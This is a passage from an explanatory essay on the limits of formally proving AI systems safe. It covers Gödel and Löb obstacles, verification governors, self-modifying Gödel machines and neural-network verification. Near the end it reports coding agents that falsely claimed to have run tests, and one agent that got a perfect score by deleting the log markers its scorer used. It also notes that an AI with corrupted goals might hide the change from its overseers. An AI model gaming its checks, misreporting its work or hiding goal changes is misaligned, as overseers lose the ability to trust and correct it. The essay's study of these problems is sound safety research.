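More importantly, a safety proof may not need to mention power at all. Legg's construction with the number h is an example. Suppose a builder doesn't know h and writes in a guess. The code shows that the program does nothing except output 0s and 1s, whatever the guess. If the guess is too high, the program may wait forever for another generator to catch up. If the guess is right, the program belongs to Pₙ. So for n above m, there is a program that is easily proved to have no effects beyond its output, but whose enormous predictive power the theory can't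 prove.

In 2016 the blog Nintil reported that ten years earlier Legg had sketched a proof that nobody can prove an AI friendly, but that "in the end it wasn't solid". One reader, jsevillamol, took the argument to be that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires proving it powerful, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The reader replied that researchers could instead assume the AI is powerful and prove statements of the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe".

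The Nintil post still saw a big gap between the simple agents that researchers had proved things about and a complete general AI. It argued that the first superintelligence would probably appear by accident during experiments, rather than from a design already proved safe. In a later note, the post called this too pessimistic about friendly AI. The forecast may turn out to be right, which would explain why nobody had a proof, but it wouldn't show that a proof was impossible.

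Separating safety from power works well for prohibitions but less well for duties. Even a stupid AI can obey "never open the valve", but only a competent one can obey "choose the treatment most likely to cure the patient". Yudkowsky's original definition of friendliness requires actions that benefit people, so a full proof of friendliness would have to include some proof of competence. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof either, because a medical AI can predict the effects of medicines without learning every sequence that a 1,000-bit program can generate.

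### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They use these words in unusual senses:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

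"Safe" in this sense means accurate, or "sound" in the vocabulary of verification, and has little to do with harm. A system can be safe while giving a poisoner accurate instructions, but getting someone's birthday wrong makes it unsafe. The 2026 revision, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, describes the result much better by replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning".

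Their main example is a system A that reads programs and judges whether they always halt. Suppose for simplicity that A always gives an answer, and always the same one for the same program. Consider this program, which calls A on its own code:

```
def godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) == "halts":
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

If A outputs "halts", the program loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never outputs "halts" for this program, so the program goes straight to its last line and stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that the program halts, but A must answer "don't know". People can therefore easily solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't a human-level reasoner as Panigrahy and Sharan define one.

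The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never answer. In that version, the program takes another program P and a trace T, a complete record of one run of A on P. It checks whether all the steps in T are ones A could have taken, which always finishes because T is finite. If they all are, and T ends with A approving P, the program runs P on (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once.

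If A is accurate, P halts whenever A approves it, so this program always halts too. But A has no chance of approving this program. If it had any, there would be a trace of that approval, and we could give the program its own code and that trace as input. The program's output would then have to equal the same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible for any finite text.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to harm by using a program much like Pérez-Acle's, which misbehaves only if the verifier approves it. This version assumes that A always finishes and does no harm while it runs.

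The problem remains even with time limits. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that asks A whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. A can't answer yes much before T steps have passed, because the program would then stop in time to make the answer false. Yet someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps, even if T steps would take a thousand years. A finite machine can settle such a question by running for about as long as the program does, but it can't always find the short proof.

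Letting a system answer with probabilities doesn't remove the limitation either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that estimates the chance that a program halts. It may abstain, but any estimate it gives must be within 0.25 of the true chance. If the system always finishes, some program halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system must always abstain on it.

### Would a trusted person do any better?

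The mathematics is sound, but a human expert would fail the same test. Suppose Ann is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, and her colleagues know this. They build a machine that asks her, "Will this machine stop after you answer?" It runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. Ann can't truthfully say yes, so she declines to answer, and the machine stops. Her colleagues could have predicted that it would stop, but if Ann had given the machine that answer, she would have made it false. By the standard Panigrahy and Sharan apply to A, Ann isn't a human-level reasoner.

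Their theorem is formally about programs, so it doesn't cover Ann herself. But her case suggests that the obstacle is her position, not a lack of insight. Another AI, B, could also prove that A's awkward program halts if it took A's accuracy as a premise, but B couldn't judge some other program. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do things no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan say explicitly that they aren't making that argument. A common objection to it is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and Ann's colleagues are in the same position when someone builds a machine around one of them.

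A's inability to solve the problem also matters less than it seems, because A could still output the true statement "If A is accurate, this program halts", which has a short proof. A user who trusts A can add the premise that A is accurate and conclude that the program halts. A can't safely assume its own accuracy, a difficulty related to Löb's theorem. This becomes important when an AI has to approve its successors, but it doesn't prevent the user and A from solving the problem together for a single program.

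Trust also plays a smaller part in the theorem than the title suggests. An accurate system fails on its awkward program whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust only gives people the premise they need to prove the answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they argue that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also describe worst cases and are still worth knowing. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI on themselves may not be implausible once AI systems are general-purpose. A company might well use the AI to check all its software, including software that uses the AI.

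Self-reference alone doesn't cause the failure, however. If a program runs A on its own code and then stops whatever the answer is, A can correctly report that it halts. The failure requires a program that does the opposite of what A predicts. An adversary could write one deliberately, but A would answer "don't know" and a cautious company would decline to run it. A sound verifier has to reject some good programs, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't show that rejecting any of them would be a loss.

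### Agents in an open world

Most of a general AI's work isn't answering yes-or-no questions about programs. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. Jilk represents the rules of behaviour as a set G of good histories, where a history lists all the agent's actions and observations so far. An agent passes verification if, after every good history, it chooses an action that keeps the history good whatever it observes next.

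Jilk uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide which agents obey a set of rules, as long as the rules forbid something and always leave the agent a permissible action. He acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a proof by hand for one agent, and that an agent that never acts is easy to verify. He objects to the labour of writing such proofs for a general AI, because every change to the code needs a new proof, and a proof for a learning agent has to cover every possible history of observations. Jilk thinks Yudkowsky's example of a computer chip is too favourable, because engineers had built chips before and could fix the specification before they began the detailed design. Nobody knows how to build a general intelligence, so its design and specification will keep changing. This was a strong practical objection in 2016. It is weaker now that AI can write very long proofs, though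 someone still has to decide what to prove after each change.

Jilk also describes an output filter that avoids most of that work. This filter, which he calls a deontological governor, tests each of an agent's actions against the whole history. The builders verify the governor once and don't have to repeat the proof when the agent learns something or when they rewrite its code.

Because the governor has access to the whole history, it can enforce limits on totals. If an agent is allowed to spend £100 and has already made two payments of £50, the governor can add them up and block a third.

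For the governor to work, every good history needs at least one safe continuation. Write h for a history, y for the next action and x for the observation that follows it. The condition is

∀h ∈ G ∃y ∀x (h followed by y and x is in G).

If the empty history is also good, then by induction the agent's history stays good forever. Jilk's written definition is too weak because it puts "for every x" before "there is a y", which would let the agent choose its action after seeing the result. His proof uses the stronger condition, so the definition is easy to repair.

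The condition can be hard to meet in practice. A car travelling too fast in fog may have no action left that is certain to avoid a crash, so the rules have to prohibit driving that fast in fog as well as crashing. They also have to prohibit every other situation that might leave no safe action. Whoever writes the rules has to identify those situations in advance, and a general AI could face a great many of them.

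Jilk thinks the hope of certainty fails here because people care about what happens in the world, but a governor can check only the signals that enter and leave a computer. Deciding which motor commands are good, given certain patterns of light and sound, requires a model of their consequences. Physics is incomplete, and many physical systems are chaotic. An AI that deals with people would also need models of psychology and society, which are much worse than those in physics.

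His example is the rule "never kill a human". The builders could forbid a list of ways to kill people, but no list would be complete, and an AI with a reason to kill someone could look for a method that wasn't on it. They could instead forbid the AI to cause a death, but then the program would need a definition of "cause". An AI that gives a driver directions has contributed to any accident on the way, but most people wouldn't say it killed anybody.

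Jilk also objects to verifying only the part of an AI that makes high-level decisions, as some researchers had proposed for robots. He imagines a component that can output "good" or "bad" but always outputs "good". Its builders can easily prove that its choices are always good, but the proof is worthless because the rest of the system determines what happens. A real planning component would do more, but a proof about it would still depend on other parts recognising objects and carrying out its plans correctly. MIRI's suggestion in 2013 that builders might design only the top layer for formal proof has the same weakness.

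Jilk concludes from this that people should stop speaking of certainty or proof that a general AI's outcomes will be good. He is right if "outcomes" means events in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had already said in 2010 that his own proposed theorem wouldn't prove that those would be good. But proofs about a general AI's actions can still be useful. A governor that reliably keeps an AI's spending below £100, for example, is useful even if nobody can predict what the AI's purchases will lead to. Jilk allows that such methods might give some confidence that one approach to general AI is safer than another.

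An agent that builds other agents is harder to govern. Its rules would have to let it build only successors that also follow the rules, and no algorithm can recognise all and only those successors. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to have the same governor. That would limit successors to the same kinds of input and output, with the same meanings, so an AI with a governor for text couldn't build one that controls a robot arm. He also doubts whether an algorithm could always recognise which actions amount to installing a governor.

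## Can a proof of friendliness survive self-modification?

An AI that can rewrite its own code can turn into a program that its builders never verified. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might well reach superintelligence this way, by building a general intelligence that then improves itself or designs something smarter. The final system's behavior would depend on how well the first one had reasoned about each change. They compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Ordinary verification could ensure that the drone follows its rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different kind of problem, because it would have far more freedom to come up with strategies that nobody expected.

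### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky wanted proofs largely because small risks accumulate over a long series of rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance p of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that n rewrites in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p, the chance that a rewrite harms the AI, is one in a million, the AI has a 37% chance of getting through a million rewrites unharmed. Its chance of getting through a billion is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. For a 99% chance of no failure in a billion rewrites, p has to be about one in 100 billion. Testing can't realistically establish a rate that low, because it would take about 300 billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident.

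The failures may not be independent, though. Suppose the AI checks every rewrite with the same tool, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being broken and approving only bad rewrites, and otherwise never makes a mistake. Each rewrite then has a risk of one in a million, but so does the whole series of a billion, because the tool either works for all of them or for none. The risk might also fall as the AI gets better at checking. If the first rewrite has a risk of one in a thousand and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below one in 500 however long the series goes on. Or the risk might rise, because later versions are more complicated. A constant risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would be low enough whether or not the failures are independent, since the chance of at least one failure in a billion rewrites can't exceed the sum of the separate chances,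 which is 1%.

The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. People who keep the old versions can undo a bad rewrite if they notice it in time. But if one rewrite in a million is bad, they could miss no more than one in 100,000 of the bad ones to get back to a 99% chance. Corrupted goals are especially hard to catch, because the changed AI will judge its next rewrite by its new goals and may have a reason to hide the change. Most rewrites needn't change the goals, though. A faster sorting routine, for example, can leave them unchanged, so the number of dangerous rewrites may be far below a billion.

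Proofs would remove the risk from faulty reasoning at each self-modification. A false axiom or a bug in the proof checker could still invalidate every proof, but that would be one risk shared by the whole series of modifications.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

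utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on as before

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber shows that this machine won't make the first small improvement it finds if waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility. The machine must prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility than carrying on as before, which includes searching for better rewrites. If waiting were better, this inequality would be false, and a machine with true axioms couldn't prove it. Some useful rewrites have easy proofs. To show that it should double the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to prove that the time saved over its lifetime outweighs the time needed to make the change, without calculating its total future reward.

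Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency isn't quite enough. For example, the axiom "Pressing the red button always brings a huge reward" may be consistent with all the machine's other axioms and still be false. A machine with this axiom could prove that it should rewrite itself to do nothing but press the red button. The axioms about the world therefore also have to be true, and nobody can prove that they are. The utility function also needn't have anything to do with people's good, so a Gödel machine could rigorously pursue a terrible goal.

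Schmidhuber anticipated the objection that, by Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provable. He replied that the theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited life will encounter a limited number of events. A simpler reply is that the machine doesn't have to judge every possible rewrite, because it can ignore any it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber accepted that it would therefore miss some good rewrites, including those whose proofs are too long to find in time.

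Speed is a severe practical problem. The proof searcher tries many small programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If some fast program would find the proofs, the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than that program. Schmidhuber correctly calls this an optimal order of complexity, but the constant can be enormous. For a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, it is about 10¹⁰⁰. The machine may eventually speed up its own searcher, but only after the slow version has found the first proof.

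A problem remains even with unlimited time. If the new program will go on rewriting itself, the machine has to show that those later rewrites will be good too. Löb's theorem rules out the natural argument, which is that they will be good because the new program will make only rewrites that it has proved to be good.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Someone who trusts T believes □φ → φ for every statement φ: if T proves it, it's true. One might expect T to be able to prove this about itself. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway:

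If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, and call the new theory U.
2. U proves that T doesn't prove φ, because if T did, φ would be true.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. So U proves that U itself is consistent.
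4. By Gödel's theorem, U must then be inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies how this affects agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves. It calls such agents "tiling" because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts, called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action, with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent never chooses anything worse than its fallback.

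The suggester might propose replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. Let G(a) stand for "action a is at least as good as the successor's fallback".

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will depart from its fallback to take an action a only if T proves G(a).
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever action a the successor takes, G(a) will be true.
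3. Getting from the first statement to the second requires □G(a) → G(a), for every action a that might come up.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for every action only if it also proves G(a) for every action. It would then prove that nothing the successor could do, including killing everybody, is worse than the fallback.

If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the agent can't complete the argument, so it rejects a successor that may be an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

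The agent could instead work out every action the successor might take and check each one separately. But then it would already know everything the successor would do, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. So anyone reasoning about a smarter successor has to do it in general terms. This is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a further paper by Fallenstein and Soares, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares used proofs because these seemed the best available model of reasoning in general terms. So it is uncertain how much the obstacle would trouble a practical AI, though an AI that wanted extreme confidence in its next version might well turn to proofs.

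### The danger of too much trust

An agent's theory can include an axiom that whatever the theory itself proves is true, but by Gödel's theorem any such theory is inconsistent, so it proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show that the problem isn't just a quirk of formal logic.

An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same position a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, next time it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it's fine to wait. But the same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

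This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids it because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. A good remedy for the obstacle has to let the agent approve sensible successors without letting it put off its work forever.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is for each agent to trust only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares complain that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times, though the builders could allow a billion rewrites by starting with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. It's more awkward that each version has to reason in a weaker theory than the one before, when the point of rewriting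 was to make the AI more capable.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each Tₙ can prove that theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true if they have the form "for every number k, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check each case. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable, because a simulation could settle what happens up to any given moment. "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, so the method works for prohibitions but not for open-ended duties. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to agents that try to collect rewards, provided that later rewards count for less. The distant future can then add only a limited amount to the total, so a computer can check claims about the total to any desired accuracy.

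Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a probabilistic system due to Christiano and others. Using probabilities had looked more promising because it doesn't require certainty that a successor reasons correctly.

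In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow up on Stuart Armstrong's remark that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They drop formal proofs and consider agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that version.

Many agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to logic. Suppose a perfect predictor is about to flip a fair coin. On heads, it will ask you for $10. On tails, it will give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying just loses you $10, so you should refuse according to standard theories of rational choice. An agent that follows one of those theories and foresees the offer would want to rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that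 pays. Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, in which an agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. Such an agent already pays, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, all at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects the results. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so the two are equally good. As they point out, this isn't very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision, and no real agent could work that way.

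The other version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between, though it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mix. If it thinks there's an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, the expected value of choosing red now is $4, and of green only $2. It will choose red, although green both times would be better, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that coordinates its choices. To prove that this version is stable, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such situations never arise. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for narrower ones.

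They describe their results as sketches and think theorems of this kind are still far from offering much practical advice. The theorems also address only an agent's motives for changing itself. An agent that never strictly prefers to change may still change when it's indifferent, and a bad agent will be as stable as a good one. The model also assumes that every self-modification works exactly as intended, whereas part of Yudkowsky's worry about a billion rewrites was that some of them wouldn't.

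### Keeping part of the system fixed

There is a way round the Löbian obstacle if the builders are willing to put the same checker into every version of the AI. Let T be a theory that they trust, and suppose the checker enforces two rules:

- The AI may act on the outside world only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
- The AI may replace itself only if it has a proof in T that the new version sends all its actions and replacements through the same checker.

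The AI can prove from the code that a copy of itself with, say, a faster suggester still uses the checker. It doesn't have to prove that T's theorems are true, because the rule about replacements concerns only how the new version is built. The builders trust T, so they can conclude that every version does use the checker, and therefore that every action it takes has a valid proof of safety and is safe.

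This works because the AI follows a rule about its successors instead of judging them by their results. It approves a successor without being able to establish for itself that the successor's actions will be safe. Every later version must also keep T and the checker, even if it discovers something better. The guarantee covers only prohibitions, so an AI could keep both rules forever by replacing itself again and again without ever doing anything useful, much like the agent with the button.

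Goertzel proposed a more ambitious fixed architecture in March 2010. He named it after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and nag it about its original goals. He renamed it GOLEM, for "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture", in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*.

The parent is the Goal Evaluator, which sits outside the rest of the system and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. A Searcher looks for new programs to run the AI, and a Predictor estimates what would happen if each one ran it. A fixed Metaprogram then installs the program most likely to achieve the goal. The Metaprogram also replaces the Searcher and the Predictor when it finds better ones. To judge a new Predictor, a hard-wired Tester checks how well it would have predicted events the AI has already recorded. The goal includes keeping this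 architecture.

Goertzel calls a system steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He conjectured that one could prove his design steadfast, assuming that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and then put it aside. He later mentioned having sketched some theorems, but he thought them too weak to be worth typing up.

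The two assumptions don't seem to be enough. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimates that a new program will leave the architecture unchanged. The Metaprogram may install that program, which then overwrites the Goal Evaluator, even though the Goal Evaluator never made a mistake. Good results on past data don't rule this out, because a radically new program may be unlike anything in the records. Making the fixed parts impossible to overwrite would prevent this, but the AI could still build a second AI elsewhere, without a Goal Evaluator, if the Predictor underestimated the consequences.

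One reader at the time, Mike Tintner, objected that a general intelligence must be able to radically change its goals, as people do when they lose their religion. Goertzel replied with the example of a man whose only aim is to please an alien god on a mountain. If the god asks for new science and new art, the man can be as creative as anybody. The example suggests that an AI with a fixed goal needn't be narrow in its methods, but it doesn't solve the problem of a goal that was wrong to begin with.

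Demski, who later worked on tiling, asked whether the Goal Evaluator could really be a simple program, since judging how good a possible future would be may take a lot of intelligence. If the evaluator is itself a general AI, another system has to keep its goals fixed, and that system may need the same safeguard, and so on. Goertzel responded by keeping a basic evaluator and letting the Searcher learn programs that imitate it but run faster. He came to think that steadfastness was the easier problem, and that the hard one was building an evaluator that would keep to the spirit of the original goals as the world changed.

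### Is lasting safety undecidable?

Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that no general method can reliably verify even systems that stay the same, also argues that no algorithm can tell whether a self-modifying system will stay safe. The argument represents self-modification by a rule Φ, which takes the code of any program and returns the code of its next version. It makes three assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
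- The silent program, which never gives any answer, counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

We say that Φ preserves a program's status if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status. This follows from Rice's theorem. By the first assumption, whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on the function the program computes. Φ preserves the status of the silent program but not that of the safe program that becomes unsafe, so the property is non-trivial and therefore undecidable.

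Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example of a suitable Φ is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and Φ removes all its answers except the one for input 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this Φ, but only because it's undecidable which programs were safe in the first place.

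The stronger conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose each of many AIs stores a different program M and answers every request by printing M's text. They are all safe. Φ turns each one into an AI that responds to request number n by running M for n steps and giving a harmful answer if M has stopped by then. The next version is safe if and only if M never stops, so no algorithm can predict its safety in every case.

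But nobody has to build an AI with a rule like that. Consider instead a rule that spends a fixed amount of time looking for a new program and a proof, in a theory T, that the new program is safe. If it finds both, it returns the new program, and otherwise it returns the old one unchanged. If T proves only true statements, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so it fails the third assumption and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Anyone who knows that the first version is safe can conclude, by induction, that all later versions will be too. (The rule might still turn an unsafe program into a safe one. That counts as a change of status in the theorem, but nobody would object to it.)

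The rule will often violate the first assumption as well. Two programs can compute the same function even if one has clear code and the other has tangled code, and a search that starts from the code may find a safe improvement only for the clear one. Even an ordinary edit such as "delete line 10" can have quite different effects on two programs that compute the same function.

One suggestion is that the AI get a new safety certificate each time it changes. Gumbau Mezquita anticipates this and objects that no general method can produce the certificate before the change happens. This is true, but the proof-first rule doesn't need a method that always succeeds. Under the rule, the AI changes its program only when it already has the certificate, and otherwise leaves the program alone.

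This defence has a gap. Φ stands outside the programs it rewrites, so every version is automatically subject to the same rule, but a real AI might be able to rewrite the rule too. It would then have to prove both that the next version is safe and that it keeps the rule, as the words "including this clause" require in the theorem Yudkowsky hoped for. The shared checker meets this requirement, but it can never change.

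The paper also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have lasting certified safety, and that such a system is no longer general. A trivial example shows that the first claim is too strong. If the first version of a program answers every input with 1, the second with 2, and so on, then every version computes a new function, yet a one-line induction proves that no version will ever give a negative answer. An AI with the proof-first rule does give up any safe improvement for which it can't find a proof. This could be a serious loss, and for a sufficiently complicated AI it might rule out nearly every improvement worth making, but the theorem doesn't show that the loss must be large.

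### Replacing proofs with tests

The best-known working descendant of Schmidhuber's idea does not use proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, observe that most changes to an AI cannot in practice be proved beneficial, so their system tries each change and measures the result on programming benchmarks.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent. If the agent can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier versions, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The system picks the next parent from the whole archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to a better agent. The agents change only the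 code around the language model, not the model itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to other language models.

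Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues refined the method later that year in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses each parent by its descendants' scores. It did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time. The system developed one agent using a small model, GPT-5 mini. When run on the larger GPT-5, that agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a version of SWE-bench.

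These systems make progress, whereas the original Gödel machine would probably not have found its first proof yet. But a benchmark can detect only fairly common failures. An agent that passed 200 tests out of 200 could still fail more than 1% of the time, and Yudkowsky's billion rewrites would require a failure rate of one in 100 billion. The tests also measure programming skill, not safety, so a change that made an agent less safe without affecting its score would still be added to the archive.

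Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran into another problem when they used the method to reduce false reports by some agents, which claimed to have run tests on their code when they hadn't. The researchers scored agents on how well they avoided this, using markers in the logs to distinguish real tool use from invented tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the fault remained but the scoring could no longer detect it. The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of every change and could read the code.

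## Can trained neural networks be verified?

The builders of today's leading AI systems did not design them for verification. They chose an architecture, which fixes the calculations a system performs, and then a training program adjusted billions of numbers called weights until the system did well on examples. The result isn't an arbitrary system, because its weights are neither random nor chosen by an adversary, and the builders can discard any network they fail to verify. But a programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it works and can turn that reason into a proof, while nobody has a comparable explanation of why a billion weights work.

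The impossibility theorems apply to a language model that writes at length or keeps notes in files, because it runs in a loop, but not to a single pass through a network, which is a finite calculation.

### One pass through a network

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers once. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to compute an absolute value:

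h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, giving 0. That makes four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > 0 | x, at most 1 |
| off | on | x < 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| off | off | x = 0 | 0 |
| on | on | never | none |

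In each case the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find the largest value of a linear formula over a box of inputs. The same method works for any ReLU network and any property that consists of linear inequalities, so these questions are decidable even though x can take infinitely many values. But there can be too many cases to check one by one, since a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

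Probably no method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. A set of test networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Each network encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, in which you choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "a or b or not c".

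Write 1 for true and 0 for false. That clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in exactly that case and 0 otherwise. If the network has one such unit for each clause and subtracts their total from 1, its first output reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, so it needs a second output to detect them. For each variable x, two more units can compute

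ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½)

which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up. The puzzle then has a solution if and only if some input brings the first output to 1 while the second stays at 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all 3-SAT puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

This is a worst-case result. The best verifiers solved all 100 of these test networks, which had up to 100 variables each. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a similar hardness claim to argue that safety through machine learning is a logical contradiction. The hardness claim doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the hardest networks in a class may be ones that nobody wants to use.

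### Long reasoning and external memory

A language model reads its own earlier tokens before it produces the next one, so the text can serve as memory. With suitable weights, the model could simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step, recording the symbol written, the new state and the direction of movement. To read the current tape cell, it would look back for the last token that recorded a write to that cell. A model that could do this without limit would be Turing-complete, and Rice's theorem would apply.

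Proofs that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are Turing complete (able to carry out any computation a computer can) all assume that some resource is unlimited. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic's 2021 proof allows the numbers inside the network to have any precision. Li and Wang's *Constant bit-size transformers are Turing complete* (2025) gives each number a fixed number of bits, but the stretch of text the model can read at once must then grow with the memory the computation needs.

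If both are fixed, the model is a finite machine. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore accepts that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete and that NP-hardness is the result that applies to them. This helps little in practice, because there are still far too many possible texts to check one by one.

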